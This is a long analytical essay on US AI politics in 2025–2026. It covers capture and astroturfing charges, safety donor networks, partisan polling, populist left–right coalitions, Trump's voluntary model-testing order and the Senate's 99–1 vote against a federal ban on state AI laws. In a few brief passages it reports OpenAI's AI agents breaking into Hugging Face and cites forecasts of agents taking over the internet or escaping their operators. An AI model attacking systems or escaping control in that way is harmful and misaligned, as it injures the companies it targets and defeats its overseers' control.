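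The record does support a different suspicion, that companies ask for regulation in general but resist particular bills. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Alex Bores, who said that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

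Anthropic gave its critics better evidence in October 2026. According to Curi, it proposed a safety bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths and would override state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed before. After a backlash, a senior Anthropic policy official retracted parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them, and California's law already uses a threshold based on deaths. But a single federal law written with help from the largest companies it regulates is much closer to what Stigler described than SB 1047 was.

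The November plan is harder to judge because its effect on competition would depend on a threshold that Congress would have to set. Large laboratories could afford resident evaluators, and small firms probably could not. Imposing the same compulsory wait on every company might also help the leader, because rivals could not use those months to overtake it. But power to block a release would threaten the companies with the most valuable models first.

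Exempting small companies would answer Sacks's objection but bring back Newsom's. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of most safeguards. It is difficult for legislators to protect small developers from the cost of the rules while also covering every dangerous model.

Sacks would rather leave the problem to product liability, which lets people sue for the harm a product causes. Constantin points out that the European Union is also moving in this direction. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring an official to approve each model. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay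 more than it owns.

The cartel charge deserves more sympathy than safety advocates usually give it. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can raise prices, which is why antitrust law restricts such agreements. Sacks told the laboratories that the easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was to agree not to build it. But rivals can carry on if only one company stops, and an agreement among them all to stop may be illegal. An antitrust exemption limited to safety measures might solve this if someone outside the companies checked how they used it.

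### What the donor network does and doesn't show

The charge of a hidden network is partly true. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico later reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped draft President Joe Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

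There are personal and financial ties to Anthropic as well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and effective altruist donor who later went to prison for fraud.

A voter could reasonably want to know all this, because congressional staff whose salaries come from a donor with strong views on AI may give those views more weight than other people's, even if nobody tells them to. Disclosing who pays each fellow would be an easy improvement.

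The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047, while Anthropic wanted a weaker version of the bill. Their public disagreement is evidence against the claim that the donors control a single plan. Open Philanthropy also published most of its grants in an online database, which is the source of much of what critics know about the network.

The source of a researcher's salary also does not determine whether the research is correct. When oil companies paid for studies that cast doubt on global warming, other scientists could show the studies were wrong by checking them. AI safety research can be checked in the same way. Sacks's doubts about METR are a reason to look closely at how it chooses its tests and what companies let it see. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it access to models and free computing.

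The same goes for Coxon's resignation. Activists may well have helped publicise it, as they usually do when an employee leaves a company in protest, but what Coxon said about Anthropic could still be accurate.

Opponents of AI rules have rich donors too, including those behind the industry's super PACs.

### Whether talk of catastrophe sells AI

Critics who make the hype charge often want more regulation. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said the letter spread hype about imaginary minds and distracted from harm that companies were already causing, such as by exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability. Roger McNamee, who complains that talk of extinction helps companies raise money, takes a similar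 position.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) is a recent version of this criticism. Dave Karpf, who has written for years about tech executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), he adds that Amodei's concern had not led him to delay the share sale.

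Investors might take a warning that AI could take over the internet as a promise that the product is powerful. But the warnings also seem to be bad for business. ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, because a slower build-out could reduce demand for chips and building materials. Curi found politicians who thought the companies were ruining their own reputation. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. Another Republican senator, Bernie Moreno of Ohio, complained in a letter to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

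A warning is weak evidence of sincerity if the person making it gives up nothing. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, a small sacrifice for a company in a close race. Asking for a law that would let officials block its products is a larger risk, if the company keeps supporting the law when Congress starts to write it.

The hype charge also does little to explain warnings from people with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, is a university professor. They could be wrong, but their warnings don't raise money for a laboratory.

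Karpf's most useful objection is about enforcement. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly answers this objection, since Amodei now says the requirements must be law. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi that nobody can trust billionaires to make decisions that keep people safe. Khanna and Karpf distrust the laboratories as much as Sacks does, but they conclude that the laboratories should not be in charge, while Sacks wants the government to stay out.

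### The hoax charge

Only the hoax charge denies that AI is dangerous, so it depends on evidence about AI rather than about the people giving the warnings. The other three charges concern motives and could be true even if AI is dangerous. A greedy company, for example, can sell a dangerous product and warn people about it.

A hoax also requires someone to know that the story is false. Most politicians and officials who resist AI rules don't accuse anyone of that. Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's fears of extinction overstated and said companies could police themselves. The fears may be overstated, and reasonable people disagree about how likely the worst outcomes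 are.

We already have enough evidence to reject the idea that the dangers of AI are entirely made up. In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that AI agents can attack a real company, though not that AI will destroy humanity. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet, a forecast anyone will be able to check by September 2027.

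Trump's own posts were inconsistent with the claim that AI's dangers are a hoax. He said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and that it had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Neither the intervention nor the power would matter much if the technology were harmless. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

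### Whether Republicans followed the president

Some Republican politicians did not accept the charge. Roll Call reported that Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to lead in designing any rules. Tillis was retiring, so he did not face a primary. Josh Hawley continued to promote his bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control.

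ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had called for slower AI development so that the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's posts to argue that Rogers would do whatever the president wanted. Four days after the posts, Rogers had not publicly responded to him.

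It is less clear how Republican voters responded to Trump's posts. If they treated the posts as a party cue, their support for AI rules should have fallen after 14 September. Pollsters often asked about AI in 2026, but none seems to have published results for a question put to Republicans both shortly before and after the posts. The table shows the closest substitutes.

| Date | View | Republicans | Democrats |
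|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Government should keep AI safety rules even if development is slower | 79% | 88% |
| June 2026 | Government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 64% | 76% |
| Before the posts | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |
| 15–16 September 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 73% | 80% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 29% | 53% |

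*Sources, from top to bottom: a Gallup survey in Public Citizen's memo, an AI Policy Institute poll in the Star-Telegram, the Annenberg survey, Trump and AI, and YouGov.*

The first row comes from *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), compiled by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation. The AI Policy Institute, whose poll appears in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, also favours tighter rules. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that majorities of both parties said the government had done too little. The party figures are from The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

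*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll taken in the two days after the posts, gives little sign that Republicans had come to agree with Trump. Among Republican likely voters, 77 percent approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure about it. Unsure voters may be the easiest to persuade, and many had probably not yet heard what Trump said.

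The poll was also small, with a margin of error of 4 points for the whole sample. If four in ten respondents were Republicans, the margin for them alone would be about 6 points. A change among Republicans between two polls of that size would have to exceed about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance, so a modest response to Trump would not be detectable.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who called the risks very serious was 24 points lower than the share of Democrats. The gap was the same size in the Annenberg survey from before the posts. The two surveys asked different questions, so the match could be a coincidence, but a party gap in late September is clearly not enough to show that Trump caused it.

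Part of the gap has come from rising concern on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Democrats may be reacting to a Republican president who is close to the tech industry. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

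Later polls did not find a collapse in support for AI regulation. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found on 22 September that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But national figures like these could stay level even if Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions.

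Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report finding that nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. Most therefore sided with Trump against a slowdown. But the option they chose included Congress writing rules, whereas Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

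Six weeks may also be too short a time to judge, since Republican and Democratic voters took years to divide over climate change.

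## The argument that AI rules protect people from oligarchs

Supporters of AI rules have their own anti-establishment argument, which is that a few very rich people are building a dangerous technology for profit, everyone else bears the risk, and only the government can stop them. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon complained in September 2026 that AI chief executives wanted to "socialize all the risk" and "keep all the upside".

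Part of this argument concerns what economists would call an externality, a harm that a business imposes on people who never agreed to bear it. Even a kind and honest factory owner can fill the neighbours' lungs with smoke. The populist part is the claim that the owners are corrupt and have bought the politicians who should restrain them. Anyone worried about the smoke will want a rule against it, and those who also think the owner has bought the town council will want to keep him from influencing how the council writes that rule.

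### Four versions of the argument

Nationalists, socialists, pastors and family campaigners all use this argument, but they have different victims in mind.

| Version | The people | The elite | What the people are losing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalist (Bannon, Hawley) | American citizens, especially Trump's voters | "Globalist" tech billionaires | Jobs, and control of their own movement | Compulsory testing and approval of models; no chips for China |
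| Left-wing (Sanders) | Working people | The richest owners and the politicians they fund | Jobs, pay and a say in decisions | A ban on superintelligence by law; a treaty with China |
| Religious (Joe Allen, evangelical pastors) | Human beings as God made them | People who want to surpass or replace humans | Dignity and meaningful work | An advisory council in 2025; compulsory testing by 2026 |
| Family-centred (Institute for Family Studies) | Parents and children | Silicon Valley and its friends in government | Children's safety and family ties | Child protection and compulsory testing |

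Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that AI was working against the working man and helping to install a rich and powerful elite. A few months later Bannon described a fight on the right between populists and "broligarchs", according to NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*.

Amy Kremer, an early leader of the Tea Party and the founder of Women for Trump, gave a fuller nationalist version in The Washington Times (2026) on 8 April. She wrote that the billionaires who had silenced both Trump after the 2020 election and anyone who questioned the official account of Covid were now posing as leaders of his movement. She added that they told Americans rules would let China win while asking for permission to sell China the chips it needed. This accusation is easier to check than most claims about motives, but it doesn't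 fit every company, since Anthropic has campaigned for tighter limits on chip exports.

Sanders cares more about work. He told the September gathering that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about it. In the spring he had objected to replacing teachers with robots, according to The Nation (2026).

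The evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump in May 2025 barely attacked elites. Moore and Rodriguez, in *Christianity in the Age of AI*, told the president that God had positioned him "for such a time as this". They opposed "smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", in a line Perrigo quotes in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. But Fox News reported that they cited Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman as witnesses to the danger, and their main request was modest, as The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* shows. A year later, about three dozen church leaders signed a much angrier letter about "unelected elites". The two groups may not include the same pastors, so the second letter doesn't show that anyone changed his mind.

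Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies includes the federal government in the elite. In March 2026 he accused it and Silicon Valley of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families", as Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reported. (Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits.)

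Kremer and Bannon avoid blaming Trump. Kremer said she knew that Trump's "heart and soul is with the American people", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* (2026). Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reported that Bannon blamed tech companies for the president's refusal to regulate. Russian peasants reasoned in much the same way about the tsar, believing he would have helped them if wicked nobles had not kept the truth from him. Blaming others lets Trump's supporters ask for AI rules without turning against him, but this explanation became harder to believe once he himself called the danger a hoax.

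### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

The oligarch argument is mostly about who controls AI, while many safety researchers fear that nobody will be able to control it. If Congress took the leading laboratories from their owners and gave them to an elected board, that would address much of Sanders's complaint, but a system that escaped its operators would be just as dangerous.

The remedies can also conflict. Strict approval rules might leave fewer companies able to build frontier models, which would concentrate power further. Breaking up the largest companies would spread power out but give inspectors more developers to watch.

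*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is an attempt to deal with both problems. The Future of Life Institute gathered conservatives, progressives, unions and churches in New Orleans in January 2026 to agree on it, and published it on 4 March. The Verge reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) that the gathering was private, which fits a little awkwardly with the movement's objection to a few people deciding AI's future among themselves.

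Bannon signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America also signed. The list has since grown to 908 people and 313 organisations, including Mustafa Suleyman, an AI executive at Microsoft.

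The 33 principles include an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, testing of chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The signers also oppose AI monopolies, bailouts and regulatory capture, but they did not decide which agency would do the testing or what to do about China. A socialist and a nationalist can both agree that companies should share AI's benefits broadly because the principles do not require them to agree on taxes.

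Hardin lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, among the supporters of the principles, but its support was qualified. In its own statement, the institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands about work, beginning with stronger labour rights.

### Scientists and former insiders

People who attack the tech elite still need someone to tell them what the technology can do. Sanders said in September that "many scientists believe" AI could surpass human intelligence, and warned that it would then escape human control. Kremer, whose grievances include the treatment of people who doubted official advice on Covid, wrote in April that "Big AI itself" expected the problems to get worse.

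The Declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The public would share the decision about research, but scientists alone would judge safety. Bannon signed it, although a consistent science-related populist would reject it because they want ordinary people to decide both.

Bannon didn't have to give up much, however, because under this rule scientists can only delay a technology he already dislikes. A harder test would come if most scientists declared superintelligence safe and his listeners disagreed.

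Former employees of AI companies have an advantage over university scientists when they address people who distrust elites. Jacob Coxon worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning over safety in September 2026. Reuters quotes Coxon as saying that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. An outsider could not easily know what the developers believe, and Coxon gave up a job to say it.

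Mudde's definition of populism also helps explain the appeal. If people belong to the elite because of their values, they can leave it by publicly rejecting those values while remaining experts. In a related experiment, reported in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal could persuade people when he argued against his own interest, for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. Nobody seems to have tested whether voters trust former AI employees for the same reason.

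Coxon's testimony is also strongest as evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. Someone who worked there can reliably report those beliefs, but the beliefs might be wrong.

The advantage disappears with people who doubt that AI is powerful. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* attacks "tech oligarchy" from the left and argues that the technology often doesn't work well even on its own terms. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute likewise wants people to recognise AI's limitations. Such critics may think that an engineer who resigns and warns of extinction is still hyping the company's technology by exaggerating its power. They would probably find a former employee more convincing on faked demonstrations or badly paid data workers.

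The unions' doubts about AI's power have become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But a system can be very good at hacking and still be a poor substitute for a teacher, so their complaint doesn't depend on AI being weak at everything.

Opponents can also claim that an insider never really left. Alex Bores was once a data scientist at Palantir, a company that sells software to the government. When he ran for Congress, attack ads accused him of profiting from Palantir's surveillance work for the immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had quit because of that work. Spitfire News reported that a Palantir co-founder was helping to pay for the ads.

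Bannon uses executives who are still in charge differently. He told Curi that the oligarchs were "finally being forced to admit they've lied from the beginning" about the dangers (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). If they lied for years, it's fair to doubt them now. The best reason to believe them is that the admission could cost them money, though Bannon also suspects them of turning the crisis to their advantage.

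### Humans First and the charge of astroturfing

Humans First began as an attempt to bring ordinary people from the left and the right into one organisation. In March 2026, 50 to 75 New Yorkers met in a Manhattan church hall to discuss AI. The organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, who had worked for the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Kremer ran the group's work with conservatives, and Joe Allen had left Bannon's podcast after five years to help start Humans First. They wanted politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

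During the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, who alleged that people linked to effective altruism had created Humans First to win over conservatives. The post received more than 21 million views, according to *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* (NBC News). Allen replied that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged".

The accusation was astroturfing, or presenting an organised and funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Much of its factual basis is undisputed. Ornstein told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, had incubated the group and lent it money. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces its early funding to Open Philanthropy. Kremer said Dustin Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, and that Humans First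 had become independent before she joined.

A group that calls itself grassroots should volunteer this kind of information. But a loan from a safety organisation doesn't make the members' opinions fake, and Allen had been attacking AI on a nationalist podcast for years. The group also demands that politicians refuse Anthropic's money, which would be a strange choice if it were a front for Anthropic, as some critics of effective altruism might suspect.

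The left-right collaboration lasted about another month. In April, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that working together had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right operated in completely different ways and that "our lexicon is different".

Becoming openly conservative did not satisfy the group's critics on the right. In June, Kremer compared the anger over data centres to the "disconnect between the elites and the base" that had produced the Tea Party, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, then accused the group of using a leftist network to set up its protests. By August, people familiar with the administration were telling Axios that nobody in Humans First had influence in the White House.

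### The May letter and the June order

Humans First had its biggest moment in between, when it sent Trump a letter on Friday 15 May 2026. Axios published the letter the following Monday. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* counts Bannon and 60 others as signers, so the roughly three dozen church leaders made up more than half. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Toscano, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Safety campaigners were therefore still involved, this time under their own names.

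The signers wanted the government to test and approve potentially dangerous frontier models before release. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and wrote that America had not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Polls suggest that many Republicans agreed. The Institute for Family Studies found that 90 percent of Trump voters supported mandatory safety testing, compared with 82 percent of all Americans (Cochrane, 2026, *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*). In a Future of Life Institute poll, 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. People from both organisations signed the letter, so a poll by a neutral organisation would be better evidence.

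White House officials had already spent weeks negotiating an executive order before the letter, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that the draft would have let companies voluntarily submit models for testing, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured it. The letter's signers asked for much more than the draft contained.

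They nearly got nothing, because on 21 May Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had telephoned him. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later president could make it compulsory. He reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

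Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. Participation is voluntary, and the text rules out any mandatory licensing or approval. Companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, where the May draft had allowed 90. (Some news reports describe this as 30 days before public release, which is not quite the same, because trusted partners may get a model well before the public does.)

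The order also covers fewer risks than the letter. Kremer and her allies worried about bioweapons and the manipulation of financial markets as well as cyberattacks. Under the order, officials measure a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model." The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the measuring process as classified, so the public can't see where the threshold is.

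Humans First welcomed the order but warned against relying on "Big Tech extremists to voluntarily do what is right". Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that it could give officials more and more control over AI.

Thierer's worry has some support. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing regime in practice. If so, Kremer's side has won part of a system of government approval. But under this system officials can approve or delay models case by case without publishing a standard, and a company with friends in the White House may do better than it would under a law.

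### Who would enforce the rules

Progressives have a related reason to be wary of allying with Humans First. The Spitfire News reporter who attended the March meeting pointed out that Trump's administration would probably enforce any federal law the allies passed, and that officials such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida could enforce the state ones. Democrats would help pass these laws but have little say in how Republicans used the new powers.

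Her example was a Florida bill, backed by Humans First and DeSantis, that would stop children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's permission. To comply, companies would probably have to check adults' ages too, perhaps by collecting identity documents. Nearly everyone at the meeting had raised a hand when asked whether they feared mass surveillance. When she asked Allen about the backlash against age checks, he dismissed it.

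She also distrusted one of the group's favourite politicians, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who had strongly hinted that she wanted an online safety bill to limit what children could read about being transgender. A progressive parent and Blackburn could both support "protecting children" but expect the same law to do different things.

McCoy answered that the allies could fight about their other disagreements later, as long as they did not have to do so under "the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. That argument is persuasive if disaster is close and the law would prevent it. It is less persuasive for a chatbot bill, because enforcing the bill could itself cause the harm that progressives fear. The allies can more easily agree to oppose a company's political donations, because that gives officials no new power over the public.

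### Legislation or presidential action

At the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon disagreed over the same question of who should hold the power. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The advertised speakers included Coxon, Blackburn, the progressive congressman Greg Casar, a Catholic archbishop, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals and several union leaders.

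They wanted different things from politicians. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi that safety should be "as important as innovation", a much weaker demand than a ban. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, said parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good online safety law for children.

Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence, and he wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the following week. Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders's summary of the risk. But he thought Congress would take too long over such a complicated subject, and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

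Bannon had a point about speed. The House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, had ruled out a moratorium. However, Bannon wanted the president to act, and the president had called the danger a hoax the day before.

Presidential action should also trouble anyone who fears oligarchs, because they have to persuade only one person to stop or delay it. In May, Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg persuaded the president by telephone to postpone the order. Rich companies can also block a bill in Congress, often easily, but once it becomes law they need another vote of Congress to repeal it.

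## Stopping the federal ban on state AI laws

A year before technology executives telephoned Trump about his order on model testing, their companies wanted Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

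### A clause in the budget bill

Supporters put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending package. The House version would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decisions.

The budget bill suited supporters of the ban because opponents could not filibuster it. It needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. But everything in such a bill has to affect the federal budget, so Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal grants, under which states enforcing AI laws would lose money. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans then worried that states could lose popular internet grants.

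The clause was also easy to miss. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, later said she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, so House leaders might have had to remove the clause if she had read it in time.

Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator whose child protection law was at risk, told Woolf that she heard about the ban only around the end of June. By then the Texas legislature had adjourned and would not meet again for two years. Hiding the clause probably helped the companies in the House and hurt them in the Senate, since people who agreed on nothing else about AI could all object to how the House had passed it.

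### What each group objected to

The most awkward opponents for Trump were Republican governors. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once his press secretary, wrote to the leaders of Congress with 16 other Republican governors, well over half of the total. They praised the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* also lists 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states as opponents. All these state officials had a personal interest as well as a principle, since the ban would have taken power away from them.

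Paxton wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the clause, though she wanted Texas to keep its regulation light. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee shared Paxton's concern about children and argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy.

Blackburn also had to consider musicians. In 2024 Tennessee, the home of the country music business, had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. A musician who feared losing work to a cloned voice had a reason to oppose the ban, even without a view on frontier models.

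Union leaders worried about jobs and lobbied against the clause. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that Republicans who broke with their party also mentioned jobs, along with deepfake videos and states' rights.

People worried about catastrophic risk also opposed the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, worked against it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *The New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt, and asked for a federal law requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their models for danger. Greene warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

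But concerns other than catastrophe seem to have moved the Senate. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress would not sell out children and local communities for "Big Tech billionaires", according to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Other people did much of the work of defeating the ban, but AI safety campaigners gained a lot, because the ban would have blocked California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

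### How the compromise fell apart

Cruz tried to save the ban by making concessions to its most sympathetic opponents. On 29 June he and Blackburn agreed on a version that would last five years and exempt some state laws, including those on children's safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. It would apply to states that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

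Even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could have argued in court that almost any strict law did. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and child safety groups also disliked the deal.

The next day Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, saying it could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell, Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to delete the ban. Cruz dropped his own proposal and blamed China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* notes that he mentioned none of the Republican state officials who had opposed him.

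The vote came shortly after four in the morning, during an all-night session in which senators had already voted at least 45 times. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the ban, and Cruz voted to delete it.

### Why the vote was so lopsided

Markey took the result as a message from a united Senate. Senator Chris Murphy explained it similarly to Weigel in November, saying that people want AI but also want protection from abuse. If they are right, populist anger had turned almost every senator against the industry.

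Deleting the clause took only 51 votes, so the 47 Democrats and allied independents needed four Republicans to join them. At least five had good reason to. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as rebels, and Blackburn and Collins had sponsored the amendment. Those five brought the total to 52, so the other 47 Republicans who voted to delete the ban did not change the outcome.

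Cruz was one of those 47, and he had certainly not changed his mind. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realised the ban didn't have enough votes. A Republican who still voted to keep it would have annoyed his governor and given a future opponent material for an attack ad, without saving the ban. Tillis had less to fear because he had just announced his retirement. Speaking generally about his new situation, he said it gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit".

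Republican leaders also had to protect the budget package, which they wanted to pass by 4 July. It passed the Senate later on the day of the AI vote, but only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie. Losing one more senator over AI would have defeated it. Some of the 47 may have liked preemption but cared much more about the tax cuts.

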